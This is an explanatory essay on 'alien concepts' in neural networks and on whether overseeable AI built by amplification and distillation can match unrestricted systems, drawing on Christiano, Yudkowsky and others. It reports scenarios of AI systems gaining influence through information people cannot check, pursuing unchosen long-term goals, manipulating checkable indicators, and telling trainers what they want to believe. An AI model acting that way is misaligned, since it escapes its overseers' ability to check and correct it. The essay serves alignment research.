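# Alien concepts in AI models, and whether a safe system can match one that uses them

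## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

In AI safety, an alien concept is a representation that a model uses to predict or decide and that matches no concept people now have. People may or may not be able to learn it. Such concepts are a worry mainly because of competition. A large neural network trained on vast amounts of data can pick up whatever distinctions help it predict, while many proposals for safe AI depend on people understanding and approving some part of what a system does. If people don't understand the most useful distinctions, systems that follow those proposals may lose to systems that don't.

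Photographs of the back of the eye, or fundus, provide a small real example. Ophthalmologists looking at one cannot tell a man's eye from a woman's better than chance, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Neural networks can, and Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that the best-known result is an "area under the curve" of 0.97. This means that, given a random photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network rates the man's as more likely to be male about 97 times in 100. Yamashita and colleagues write that the features the network relies on remain elusive, even after researchers have applied heat maps of its attention and quantitative analysis.

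Researchers can name some of these features. The same Japanese group measured 42 properties of the fundus, such as its colour at nine places and the angles of the main vessels, and a simple regression on those numbers gave the right sex 80.4% of the time in people over 40. Women tend to have a more oval optic disc and vessels that run closer to the centre of vision. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a search for features that started from a network. Its researchers tuned the network on 4,746 photographs, used explainability tools to guess at what it had picked up, measured the candidates, and found significant sex differences in 400 new images. The gap between 80.4% and 0.97 is also narrower than it looks, because the first is an accuracy and the second is an area under the curve. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs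 using automated deep learning* (2021) had an area under the curve of 0.93, but its accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from its own data source and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an outside clinic. It is still unclear whether the rest of the pattern is a single unfamiliar concept or a great many small, ordinary differences added together.

People can trust this network without understanding it, because the patient's sex is on record and anyone can count the errors. Suppose instead that a network recommends a design for a city's transit system based on a pattern just as hard to name, and that the results will take ten years to come in. The people in charge can accept a recommendation they do not understand, or refuse it and give up whatever advantage the pattern offered. The question is whether a system that people can properly oversee can match one that uses such patterns freely. In *AMA*,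 a public question session from 2021, Paul Christiano listed how "alien" the knowledge of machine-learning systems will be among the really important questions in alignment, and said he thought nobody had written it up well.

### Representations and concepts

A neural network's internal state at any moment in its computation is a long list of numbers called activations, z = (z₁, …, zₘ). Any rule that sorts the possible states into two groups defines a property of the network, but nearly all such properties are useless. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on this subject, counts a structure in the activations as a representation only if it tracks a regularity across a range of contexts and takes part in the computation in a reproducible way. One example it cites is a direction in the activations of chat models that is associated with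 refusing a request. The models refused much less when researchers removed this direction, and more when they added it.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a "machine concept" as a property of an input whose value is fixed by some function of the machine. "The machine would refuse this request" and "neuron 1383 fires" are both machine concepts, and so would be an idea in a superhuman chess program that no grandmaster has had. Nobody needs to have a word for the concept. The definition also comes with a test of human understanding, in which a person predicts the concept's value for new inputs and their answers are compared with the machine's. By that standard, someone can grasp a concept without being able to define it, much as people recognise a musical style.

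Pierucci and colleagues write M for the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X for the remainder, M \ H. X is narrower than the class of alien concepts, which can include ideas that nobody was likely to have but that anybody in the field could follow once explained. They exclude such ideas from X.

The paper uses a counting argument to show that X is not empty. There are only countably many finite descriptions, but an idealised network has infinitely many internal states, and the subsets of an infinite set are uncountable, so some properties of the network have no description. This is correct, but it is weak evidence about actual models. The height of the mercury in a thermometer also has indescribable properties in this sense, and no one thinks thermometers have alien concepts. Having a finite description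 is also very different from being intelligible to humans, as neuron 1383 shows. Pierucci and colleagues themselves treat it as an empirical question whether trained models use any distinctions that people cannot interpret. Their more practical contribution is to distinguish finding a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a structure, measure when it is active and establish what happens when they alter it, and still be unable to state what it represents.

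### What has to be comprehensible

Something is comprehensible if a person can understand it, given reasonable time and tools. In arguments about alien concepts, "it" can be any of three things:

- the model's internals, meaning its weights and activations;
- its written reasoning, meaning the text it produces on the way to an answer;
- its outputs, meaning the answers or plans that somebody has to judge.

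The retina network's internal workings are obscure and it produces no written reasoning, but a child could read its output. Yamashita and colleagues compare it to game-playing programs, which consistently suggest the best moves in chess, Go and shogi, often with no clear rationale. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see where the knight goes, but it is harder to judge whether the move is good. For oversight, an output is comprehensible only if a person can make that judgment.

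People switch between these senses, and their arguments often fail as a result. If a language model writes out a solution in steps that a mathematician approves, we still learn rather little about its internals. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method called the Jacobian Lens, which picks out patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. Those patterns are a specific part of the model's activity, and readable prose doesn't show whether the rest is equally familiar. A model may also represent an ordinary fact that its text never mentions, so having familiar internal concepts doesn't guarantee that the text reveals them.

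The prediction that the best networks will have unreadable internals counts against safety methods that require readable internals. Other methods confined to human concepts require only reasoning steps a person would approve, or plans a person can judge. Showing that these must also fall behind would take a further argument that good reasoning steps or good plans will be unreadable too. The reassuring arguments have the same gap. People can check a retina network's labels, but that is no reason to expect they can check a ten-year transit plan.

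### Amplification and distillation

The overseer is whoever judges a model's work and supplies its training signal, the examples or scores it learns from. The overseer may be a person working alone or with help from AI systems. A person alone cannot give a useful signal on work they can neither do nor evaluate. One way to build a stronger overseer is amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts and gives them to many copies of an AI assistant. Distillation then trains one fast model to reproduce what this slow team does. Each round's model becomes the assistant in the next round.

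Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method on five toy problems. The easiest to follow uses a permutation σ of 64 items, which is a table saying where each item moves. A question asks where item x ends up after k moves, written σᵏ(x). The overseer can look up single moves in the table, and knows two ways of splitting a question:

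σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Training then goes roughly like this.

1. The assistant begins by answering at random and is no help. The overseer can still handle two or three moves by reading the table, and the assistant trains on those answers until it can give them itself.
2. Asked about six moves, the overseer puts two questions to the assistant: where is x after three moves, and where is *that* item after three more? In this way the team answers questions of four to seven moves, and the assistant trains on the results.
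3. Asked about 13 moves, the overseer asks for six, then for six more, and looks up the last one in the table. This covers eight to 15 moves.
4. Two more doublings take the assistant to 63 moves.

In the actual experiments, the stages overlapped and a short hand-written program stood in for the person. A second network learned to imitate how that program split questions, so the program was needed only about 7,000 times for this task. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples across the toy problems. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues chose problems that a program could already split up, and they acknowledge that the results are therefore no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

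OpenAI, where the three worked at the time, compares the process to the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In that training, a slow search improves on the network's choice of move, and the network then learns to make the improved choice without the search. The rules of Go determine the winner, but in amplification the standard for a good answer comes only from how the person splits questions and combines the replies.

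The sub-questions exist only during training. The final model is an ordinary trained network with no restriction on its internals, and the procedure it has learned "will generally not mirror the structure used in training", as Christiano and colleagues put it. It may treat the problem as a whole. In the permutation task, for instance, a network could work out that x sits on a loop of five items, so that 13 moves lead to the same place as three, even though the overseer never reasoned about loops. The training would not discourage this, because the network's score depends only on matching the team's answers.

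Human limits affect an amplified system through its training signal. If no way of splitting a question lets the person and the assistants reach a good answer, the model gets no good answer to learn from. But this does not restrict the system to human thoughts, and a person who approved every step in training would not necessarily approve of what happens inside the finished network.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with access to a model M. In the idealised case, where M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M) with unlimited data, model size and training time, the result approaches a fixed point that Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". This is a tree of people, each of whom answers a question by passing sub-questions to further copies of themselves, who may do the same. People disagree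 about how much such a tree could work out. HCH describes the answers the model is trained to give, and the trained network does not literally contain a tree of people.

A strong enough overseer would remove the original worry. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described the aim as an overseer that knows everything the model knows and can therefore oversee it adequately. Alien concepts make this aim harder to achieve, because a model that relies on them may hold information that its overseer cannot check directly.

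### Why the safe system has to keep up

Competitiveness is how close a safe system comes to the best unsafe alternative. Hubinger divides it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

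A method can pass one test and fail the other. Amplification doubled the computation needed for training on the toy problems, and a leading developer might well accept a similar increase on a real system. Once trained, the model runs like any other network. Hubinger ties its performance to HCH, the tree of people it is trained to imitate. If the work needs flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, the system will fall short however little computation its training took.

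A safe system needs to keep up with its rivals because companies and governments that can get a stronger system have a reason to use it, and an unused safe system doesn't protect anyone from the stronger one. Hubinger considers the limiting case, a proposal to do nothing, which has no risk of directly causing a catastrophe but doesn't change what would have happened anyway. A safe system that is much weaker than its rivals comes close to this. A rule that bound every developer would relax the requirement to keep up, but a method that needs such a rule is much harder to get adopted.

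Researchers hold four broad views on the question. One is that systems confined to human concepts will lose to systems without that limit. Another is that people can reach the same results as an unrestricted model by combining steps they approve of, whatever route that model would take. A third is that strong models will mostly use concepts that people already have or can learn. The last is that people can safely use a model with unfamiliar concepts if they can extract its knowledge or check its conclusions.

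## The case that systems limited to human concepts will be outperformed

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment as a field, published a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the first item, he points out that DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed everything people had worked out about Go after about a day of playing against itself, without using any human games. Anyone who expected it to get stuck near human level, once it had nobody left to learn from, would have been wrong. In item 33, he writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He thinks the contents of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would very likely not translate into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers that make up the model.

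Neither item gets as far as the conclusion that a system limited to human concepts will lose. Christiano supplied most of the missing steps in a 2020 essay on what he calls inaccessible information. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training can take a model past what people know, and the model need not use concepts that people have.
2. Some of what it learns will be inaccessible: people can neither check it nor get it as a by-product of training on things they can check.
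3. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't just give their AI systems goals that are easy to check.
4. Inaccessible information is a competitive advantage.
5. Some AI systems will be able to use it to gain influence, for example in pursuit of a long-term goal that happens to be accessible.

If all of these premises hold, people who act only on what they can understand and check will lose influence to systems without that limit. Christiano gives the last three premises as the conditions that make inaccessible information a safety problem. Without systems that can use this information for their own ends, he writes, people would only be missing an opportunity.

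### What the Go programs show

AlphaZero is good evidence that training can take a system past human knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the system got there with concepts people lack. A program could beat every professional by weighing the same considerations they do, only more accurately and over more positions, and match results can't show whether it did. Yudkowsky's grounds for the claim about GPT-3 are weak too, since he also writes that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking.

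A more recent version of the argument concerns comparisons between neural networks and brains. Many researchers who make these comparisons treat a network's resemblance to the brain as a sign of progress. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, a post on MIT's Poggio Lab blog, Cheung (2026) argues that this makes sense only up to human level. He thinks that developers who force a system to process information exactly as a person does implicitly cap it at what a person can do. His example is Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. A human player had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing that move, and it helped AlphaGo win the game.

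The move was unfamiliar as an output, but that is little evidence about the representations behind it. "Exactly as a person does" is also a much stricter limit than the safety proposals set. Amplification, for instance, doesn't restrict the trained network's internals. Cheung himself recommends judging AI by outcomes such as inventions and cures, which is workable when people can see the outcomes and tell whether they are good.

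In Go, the rules decide who has won, so developers can train a system on the results. Most tasks have no such perfect scoring rule. Nobody can replay a transit plan ten thousand times and count how often it succeeds. This makes Go a poor guide to those tasks, but it also leaves the unrestricted developer without reliable results to train on. If both developers have to rely on human ratings, what the raters can see will shape both systems. The unrestricted system will outperform the other only if it picks up useful knowledge elsewhere and applies it to the task. Christiano's essay describes how it might do that.

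### Inaccessible information

His main example is a model trained to predict what a person named Alice will say next. The trainers can compare each prediction with what she actually says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of her thoughts, but this doesn't enable it to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" The trainers also can't grade its answers to that question, because they have no record of her thoughts.

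Information is accessible, on Christiano's definition, if it belongs to the smallest set that is closed under two mechanisms:

- **Direct checking.** If people can check X for themselves, given other accessible information, then X is accessible.
- **Transfer.** If the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y, then Y is accessible.

The set of accessible information starts with whatever people can check unaided. It then grows to include whatever those facts allow them to check, and whatever else the simplest models of all this information provide, until repeating these steps adds nothing new. Everything outside the set is inaccessible. Checking is a matter of degree, but Christiano simplifies by asking whether people can test a claim even once during training. For example, they can use randomised experiments to test claims about what Alice would do in various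 conditions, but only in conditions they can create.

Transfer is the less certain of the two mechanisms. A model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year correctly. If the simplest way to predict a day were to simulate all the physics, the same simulation could run for longer. Christiano calls this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He is more confident that a model of Alice's behaviour won't automatically start describing her thoughts. The model already computes nearly everything a description requires, but it still needs some extra machinery to turn its representation into one.

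Most of his other examples also pair something people can check with something they can't:

- "What's on my financial statement?" and "How much money do I really have?"
- "What do I see on my computer screen?" and "Is my computer compromised?"
- "Is this argument convincing?" and "Is this argument correct?"

A commenter objected to the transfer rule on the grounds that the simplest model that gets the checkable questions right might give false answers to all the others. Christiano replied that he counts information as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly. He sketched a version that he described as more formal but less correct. In it, a question is a function f that has a value in every possible world, w is the actual world, and R is some way of encoding questions as inputs. A question f* is accessible by transfer if there is an input r* such that the simplest function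 taking R(f) to f(w), for every accessible f, also takes r* to f*(w). This means that the simplest model that answers all the accessible questions also answers this one, provided that someone finds the right way to ask. The commenter was not satisfied, and had some reason not to be, because people may be unable to tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one. Information can therefore count as accessible even when nobody has grounds to trust it.

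Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that people want models to draw on inaccessible information too, but that every training method they know of relies on the accessible kind. Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' positions accurately. To learn the laws of motion, they then train it to write an explanation alongside each prediction. Because they don't know the laws, they can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible. A model can therefore do well by telling its trainers what they are inclined to believe.

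A reader of Flint's post questioned whether this network would have discovered Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted the sky well with models that bore little resemblance to those laws. Accurate predictions show that a model has captured some regularity, but not that it contains, in any form, the fact people are asking about.

Inaccessible information and alien concepts are also different, although people tend to discuss them together. Everyone understands happiness, but whether Alice is happy may still be inaccessible. The retina network is the reverse case, because its features are obscure but its answers are accessible. Much of Christiano's argument would therefore still hold if models thought entirely in human concepts. Alien concepts make the problem worse because people can't check a claim they can't state.

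### Why intuition is harder than theory

Scientific theories already have some of these features. Physicists inferred the electron from the behaviour of larger things, and the main reason to believe in it is that the theory keeps making good predictions. The claim that the Higgs boson has a certain mass means nothing to someone who hasn't learned the theory. Christiano isn't worried about theories like this, because they are usually extremely simple. A physicist can write one down, and anyone with the training can learn it and derive new predictions from it.

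Christiano is much more worried about the AI equivalent of intuition. Someone may have a strong sense that Alice doesn't like them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. They may have little justification except that their intuitions took a long time to form and have mostly been right, so there is no short statement a colleague could learn from them. He remarks that choosing beliefs by how well they fit the data starts to look a lot like machine learning. A large network could have many such intuitions about things that no person has enough experience to have intuitions about.

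How much this hurts an overseer depends on whether the intuition has a track record people can inspect. Within a few months, people can test a programmer's sense of which code will cause trouble. A judgment based on the same kind of intuition is harder to oversee when its results come too late to check, or never come.

### What a competitor gains from it

Christiano's case that inaccessible information is an advantage relies mainly on an imaginary company that makes every decision by A/B test, showing two versions of something to random groups of people and keeping whichever scores better on an easily checked metric. He thinks this company would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, customers would lose goodwill toward it, research would stop, good people would refuse to work there, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He expects people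 who rely on checkable stand-ins to lose to AI systems that take everything into account, just as this company would lose to one with ordinary managers.

Even an obvious measure of success, such as a company's bank balance, may fail. The balance is easy to read, but its value depends on who really controls the account and what would happen if the owner tried to spend the money. A company can also make a visible gain while doing itself harm it doesn't notice, such as alienating an important ally. Rivals have a strong incentive to tempt it into such trades by hiding the harm.

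The comparison shows that ignoring whatever one can't measure does serious harm, but not that overseers have to be so ignorant. The managers who would save this company understand maintainable code and goodwill, and neither is an alien concept. An overseer with many AI assistants could investigate the code, the customers and the regulators, and would be much better informed than a company with a page of metrics. The argument holds only if there are important facts that even this overseer can't reach.

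Alien concepts can give a system a large advantage even if they improve each decision only slightly. In a constructed example, two forecasters each place 10,000 bets of one unit at even money. The first uses only concepts that its overseers approve of and is right 55% of the time, so it wins 5,500 bets, loses 4,500 and gains 1,000 units. The second uses any pattern it can find and is right 57% of the time, so it wins 5,700, loses 4,300 and gains 1,400. The extra two percentage points of accuracy bring 40% more profit because the expected gain from n bets is n(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right, so only the margin above 50% counts.

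The difference is larger if they can reinvest their winnings. At even money, a forecaster's funds grow fastest in the long run if it stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of them on each bet, which is 10% for the first forecaster and 14% for the second. After 200 such bets with the expected proportion of wins, the first has multiplied its funds by about 2.7 and the second by about 7.1.

Over a small number of decisions, luck can hide the advantage. If each forecaster places 100 one-unit bets, the expected gains are 10 and 14 units, and luck will typically move either figure by about 10. Someone who chose between them on this record could easily choose the worse one. A city that plans a new transit system every 20 years would never notice a two-point edge, while a trading firm would notice it fairly soon. The example also assumes the two-point edge and is no evidence that unfamiliar concepts would provide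 it. Over 10,000 bets, the advantage would be gone if the better forecaster cost 400 units more to run.

### Strategy-stealing

Christiano connects this to a more general assumption, which he discusses in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that its holders can use for whatever they later decide on.

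In the 2020 essay, A is a plan that an AI could pursue for some arbitrary end, and A* is a counterpart that would help people get what they want over the long term without putting them at a disadvantage in the short term. If A is to earn money, build factories and eventually turn everything into paperclips, A* might be to earn the same money and build the same factories, but keep both under human control. If there is an A* for every A, and most people's AI systems follow plans like A*, the AI that makes paperclips never outcompetes them.

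People can't rely on A* unless they can recognise it. If "A leads to paperclips" is accessible but "A* leads to human flourishing" is not, the paperclip-maker knows to choose A, while people can't reliably pick A* out from the many plans that look equally good.

In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai doubted that a well-behaved AI could copy its rivals in this way. Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, which means roughly that they respect their users' wishes and leave them in control. Dai objected that such a system will also respect its users' mistakes, including their failure to understand a subtle strategy, and people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. He also accused Christiano of using "short-term preferences" to mean very narrow preferences (such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday) when discussing safety, and very broad ones (such as wanting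 to acquire influence) when discussing competitiveness.

Christiano answered that he meant what users would prefer on reflection, which can differ from what they would say if asked. The narrow preferences applied to individual steps of training. The deployed AI would learn from an even smarter system, which would value resources using everything that unaligned AIs know about them. This answers Dai only if the smarter system has that knowledge and its judgments reach the user's AI. A year later, in the discussion of inaccessible information, a reader asked Christiano whether preferences on reflection might themselves be inaccessible. He agreed that they might, because they depend on how good a situation actually is. The 2019 reply therefore assumes an overseer that the 2020 essay gives reasons to doubt we can build.

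None of this makes strategy-stealing impossible. Dai pointed out that the "assumption" works more like a goal that researchers could try to make true, and Christiano said he would be happy to have a better name for it. Christiano counts it as a failure of alignment if unaligned systems identify a resource as valuable and aligned ones don't.

### The asymmetry between flourishing and danger

Christiano thinks inaccessible information handicaps people more than it handicaps dangerous AI systems. To optimise for human flourishing, a system needs access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for people, whereas a dangerous system needs access only to *some* long-term goal that gaining influence would help it achieve.

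His example of such a goal is total reward over the next 50 years, which a model might come to predict as an extension of total reward over the next 50 minutes. A model may instead transfer to some other quantity that is natural in its own representations and that nobody chose. Alien concepts would increase the number of goals a system could end up with, and people might not be able to describe the goal it had.

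Christiano is quite sceptical that people could escape the asymmetry by settling for a quantity they can check. Smiling faces on cameras are no substitute for happiness, because we care about what happens inside people's heads. We also care about places and times too far away to inspect. If nobody can check much of what happens in the world, something may also be manipulating the indicators that people can check.

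The comparison between one quantity and many is a statement about odds, and the odds depend on premises that Christiano leaves open.

Somebody still has to build a system with a long-term goal, on purpose or by accident, and he sets aside how likely that is and how bad the result would be. The system's predictions also have to be accurate over 50 years, and he says he doesn't know whether predictions are accurate over one. If models are poor at long-range prediction, that also protects people from the paperclip-maker. He answers that a model with the abilities and knowledge needed for planning will probably use them in some way in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how models generalise.

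Shah found the idea important and "deceptively hard to reason about". What a person would say is at least somewhat accessible, and human reasoning may hold up well when people continue it for a very long time. He thought AI systems were reasonably likely to inherit this property. If they did, the main danger would be that they applied their reasoning to the wrong goal, and inaccessible information would matter less.

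### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Flint takes Christiano's argument as a strong case against black-box training, in which developers judge a network only by its outputs and let an automated search find one that scores well. He suggests that AI developers could do more design from principles they understand, as engineers do with airplanes and microwaves. Christiano replied that for now such approaches are "being badly outperformed by search". Another commenter similarly said that very smart people spent a long time trying to engineer sophisticated systems without search, and that it didn't go very well until they began to use search on a very large scale.

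This is probably the best historical evidence that insisting on human understanding reduces performance, though the size of the reduction varies a good deal. One participant in the discussion of Flint's post noted that Go programs that rely on search are far better than those that don't, but that MuZero is only somewhat better than AlphaZero. MuZero is a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of the game, while AlphaZero's designers built more of the high-level structure by hand. Designing a system by hand also doesn't determine what it will learn. Its designers may understand it at first, but once it has read a book, it will contain things they didn't put there.

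A reviewer of Christiano's essay went further and argued that some trade-off between safety and performance is probably inherent. Amplification trains a model on what a person would come up with after thinking about a problem for a certain time. This is a proxy for what people want to know, which is how to achieve their goals. A paperclip-making AI needs no proxy and can apply everything it knows directly to making paperclips. Even if the proxy is never misleading, relying on it makes the safe system perform worse. The reviewer expected any method of unlocking inaccessible information to reduce performance in a similar way or create another way to attack the system. The reviewer instead proposed securing a period in which people have deployed aligned superhuman systems but no dangerous rivals, and using it to set up a defence.

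The detour is a real mechanism, but the reviewer doesn't quantify its effect. Some of that effect is also limited to training, because the trained network can use shortcuts of its own.

In an earlier exchange about safety and performance, Christiano accepted that an aligned system would be more expensive to run, and asked whether the extra cost was nearer 1,000% or 0.1%. He found both quite plausible. His theoretical question was whether the overhead is linear. If the best unsafe system costs C, linear overhead means the safe one costs (1 + k)C for some fixed k, so the extra cost is always the same percentage of C. With sublinear overhead, the extra cost grows more slowly than C, so the percentage shrinks as systems get more expensive. If the extra cost grew with the square root of C, for instance, a system 100 times as expensive would have only ten times the extra cost, and the percentage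 would fall to a tenth of what it was. Christiano guessed that the overhead is sublinear, and had seen no strong argument to the contrary.

Both possibilities assume that a developer can recover the lost performance by spending more. Inaccessible information could be a worse problem, because a bigger budget doesn't help an overseer who has no way of reaching a fact. Christiano expects amplification to run into knowledge of this kind eventually. He nevertheless called amplification by far the best concrete strategy for alignment at the time, and described his argument as "pretty informal", with a reasonable chance that someone could find a solution in one of its gaps. One gap he named is that careful deduction might be enough to justify most interesting conclusions, in which case models would build up little important knowledge that people couldn't reach. He doubted this would hold in the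 long term, and was unsure how soon it would fail.

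## The case that human-approved steps can reach the same conclusions

Supporters of amplification hope that, given enough people and time, people can reach nearly any useful conclusion through small steps that each make sense to them. If so, an alien concept saves a model some work, but people can find the same answer without it. They also have to find it at a price developers will pay.

### Weak and strong HCH

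HCH, the idealised tree of people, has a weak and a strong form. In weak HCH, the people only pass questions down the tree and answers back up. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up thinking, gives a simple example in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes. To find 351 × 5,019, the top worker asks one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019. They reply 1,505,700 and 250,950. A third copy adds these to 5,019, and the top worker returns 1,761,669.

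Weak HCH can do much more than arithmetic. A worker who runs out of time can write notes on their progress and pass the notes to a copy of themselves. The tree can therefore do whatever one person could do by thinking for a very long time, as long as each worker can read the notes and add to them within a session. It can then do the work of a team of such people, or of a company made up of teams.

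Message size limits what this tree can handle. A worker with 15 minutes can't read a list of a million numbers, let alone sort it. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are labels that stand for data. A worker can open a pointer to see a small part of the data, or pass it on unopened. In strong HCH, workers can also talk with a particular copy over several messages and use a shared memory.

Ought notes that the tree can run any computation if it has sub-questions and pointers. The argument uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of symbols, a current position on the tape and a fixed table of rules. Each worker reads the symbol at the current position, follows the rule for it and hands over to the next worker. For example, workers can add one to the binary number 1011, which is eleven, by starting from the right and following two rules. A worker who sees a 1 changes it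 to a 0 and moves left, and a worker who sees a 0 changes it to a 1 and stops. The first two workers each change a 1 to a 0, and the third changes a 0 to a 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program if the right symbols are on the tape, so a large enough tree can too.

None of the three workers needed to know that the symbols were a number. Similarly, a tree of people could run a trained network, alien concepts included, by doing all its multiplications by hand, and nobody would understand the output any better. The optimistic view therefore needs the stronger claim that people can find the right steps themselves and understand them well enough to judge the result.

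### Chains of easier insights

The usual argument for this is that every difficult or creative insight is a chain of easier ones. For example, a person can split work on a hard mathematical problem into listing possible approaches and trying each one, even though progress may look like a single leap. They can split the listing step further into identifying features of the problem and looking for solved problems that share them.

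One defence of the claim asks whether someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. (The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.) The defence supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, since people below that level made most of the progress in mathematics so far. It then supposes that someone with an IQ of 160 would need 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. The total is

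2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

Most people intuitively think the person with an IQ of 120 would never manage it. The counterargument is that nobody has good intuitions about what two billion years of reflection can achieve.

That is a fair point about intuitions, but the exchange rate of 100 to one is a guess. At 1,000 to one, the answer would be two trillion years. Worse, there may be no exchange rate at all. If a proof is too large for someone to keep track of, or if they make mistakes faster than they find them, more time won't help. Christiano thinks there is a threshold, with chimpanzees below it and most people above it. In a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, published by Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, he said he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time. The optimistic view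 depends heavily on this assumption.

Even if the proof is reachable in principle, someone still has to do the thinking. Two billion years is about 70 trillion sessions of 15 minutes. The world's eight billion people could do that much thinking in three months if they never slept and the work divided perfectly. But in the argument, one person thinks for two billion years and each year's work builds on the last, so adding people would save little time.

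### What the tree costs and how distillation helps

Go is a useful case for working out the cost, because it is obvious how to split the task. A worker considers each legal move and asks a copy how good the resulting position is, and the copy does the same for the opponent's replies. With about 250 legal moves per position, looking four moves ahead means considering

250⁴ = 3,906,250,000 positions.

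At a minute per position, choosing one move would take over 7,400 years. Looking two moves further ahead would multiply that time by 62,500.

Distillation avoids most of this computation by training a network to give the tree's answers directly. Suppose each round of training looks only one move ahead and uses the previous round's network to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network learned each round's results perfectly, four rounds would give it the same evaluations as a four-move search. With a million training positions per round, the whole process takes 4 × 1,000,000 × 250, or one billion, evaluations. This is about a quarter of what the full search needs for a single position, and the finished network can then evaluate any new position in a single pass.

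Real networks learn the results imperfectly. In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky describes the trained Go program as stronger than the search it started from, but weaker than the broader, deeper search it approximates. Training a network also reduces computation only if the tree's answers follow patterns that the network can learn from a limited sample. Those patterns may be unfamiliar to people, so the training that makes amplification practical can also introduce alien concepts.

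Yudkowsky doubts that the comparison with Go carries over to tasks without a winner. He imagines a network whose Go moves get better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 iterations, runs it for longer from there, and repeats the process. If the original network stops improving at some point, so will its successors, because the process includes no outside measure of which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought people eventually converge on good enough answers.

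In 2016, Christiano was less sure how powerful such systems could be. He wrote in *Humans consulting HCH* that they can't be more capable than the predictor or learning system they are built on, and that he didn't know whether they would match it. Making the person at the nodes of the tree more guarded makes the system more likely to reflect that person's interests, but also less capable.

### The Hessian-free challenge

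Yudkowsky's challenge in the MIRI exchange was to explain how a tree of people could invent something that none of them has the background to understand. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that he admitted was slightly out of date because people had stopped using it.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce its error L(θ). The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. It is useful because, if g is the current gradient, a good adjustment d is often one that solves Hd = −g. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods never write the table out. They need only its effect on one direction v at a time, and they can get this from two gradients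 and a small number ε:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)) / ε.

Each worker in the challenge runs for at most one day in total. The workers are clever but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and could barely reach algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky wanted a task with no simple human metaphor. A second derivative is like acceleration, but he knew of no similar metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He thought that even if one existed, nobody would be likely to invent it without understanding calculus.

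Yudkowsky could see only one way for such workers to succeed: they would have to carry out the steps of a program that none of them understood. Each would then be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", and their good intentions would not affect what the program did. When he had earlier asked what a large team would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and route each other's phone numbers without understanding the whole.

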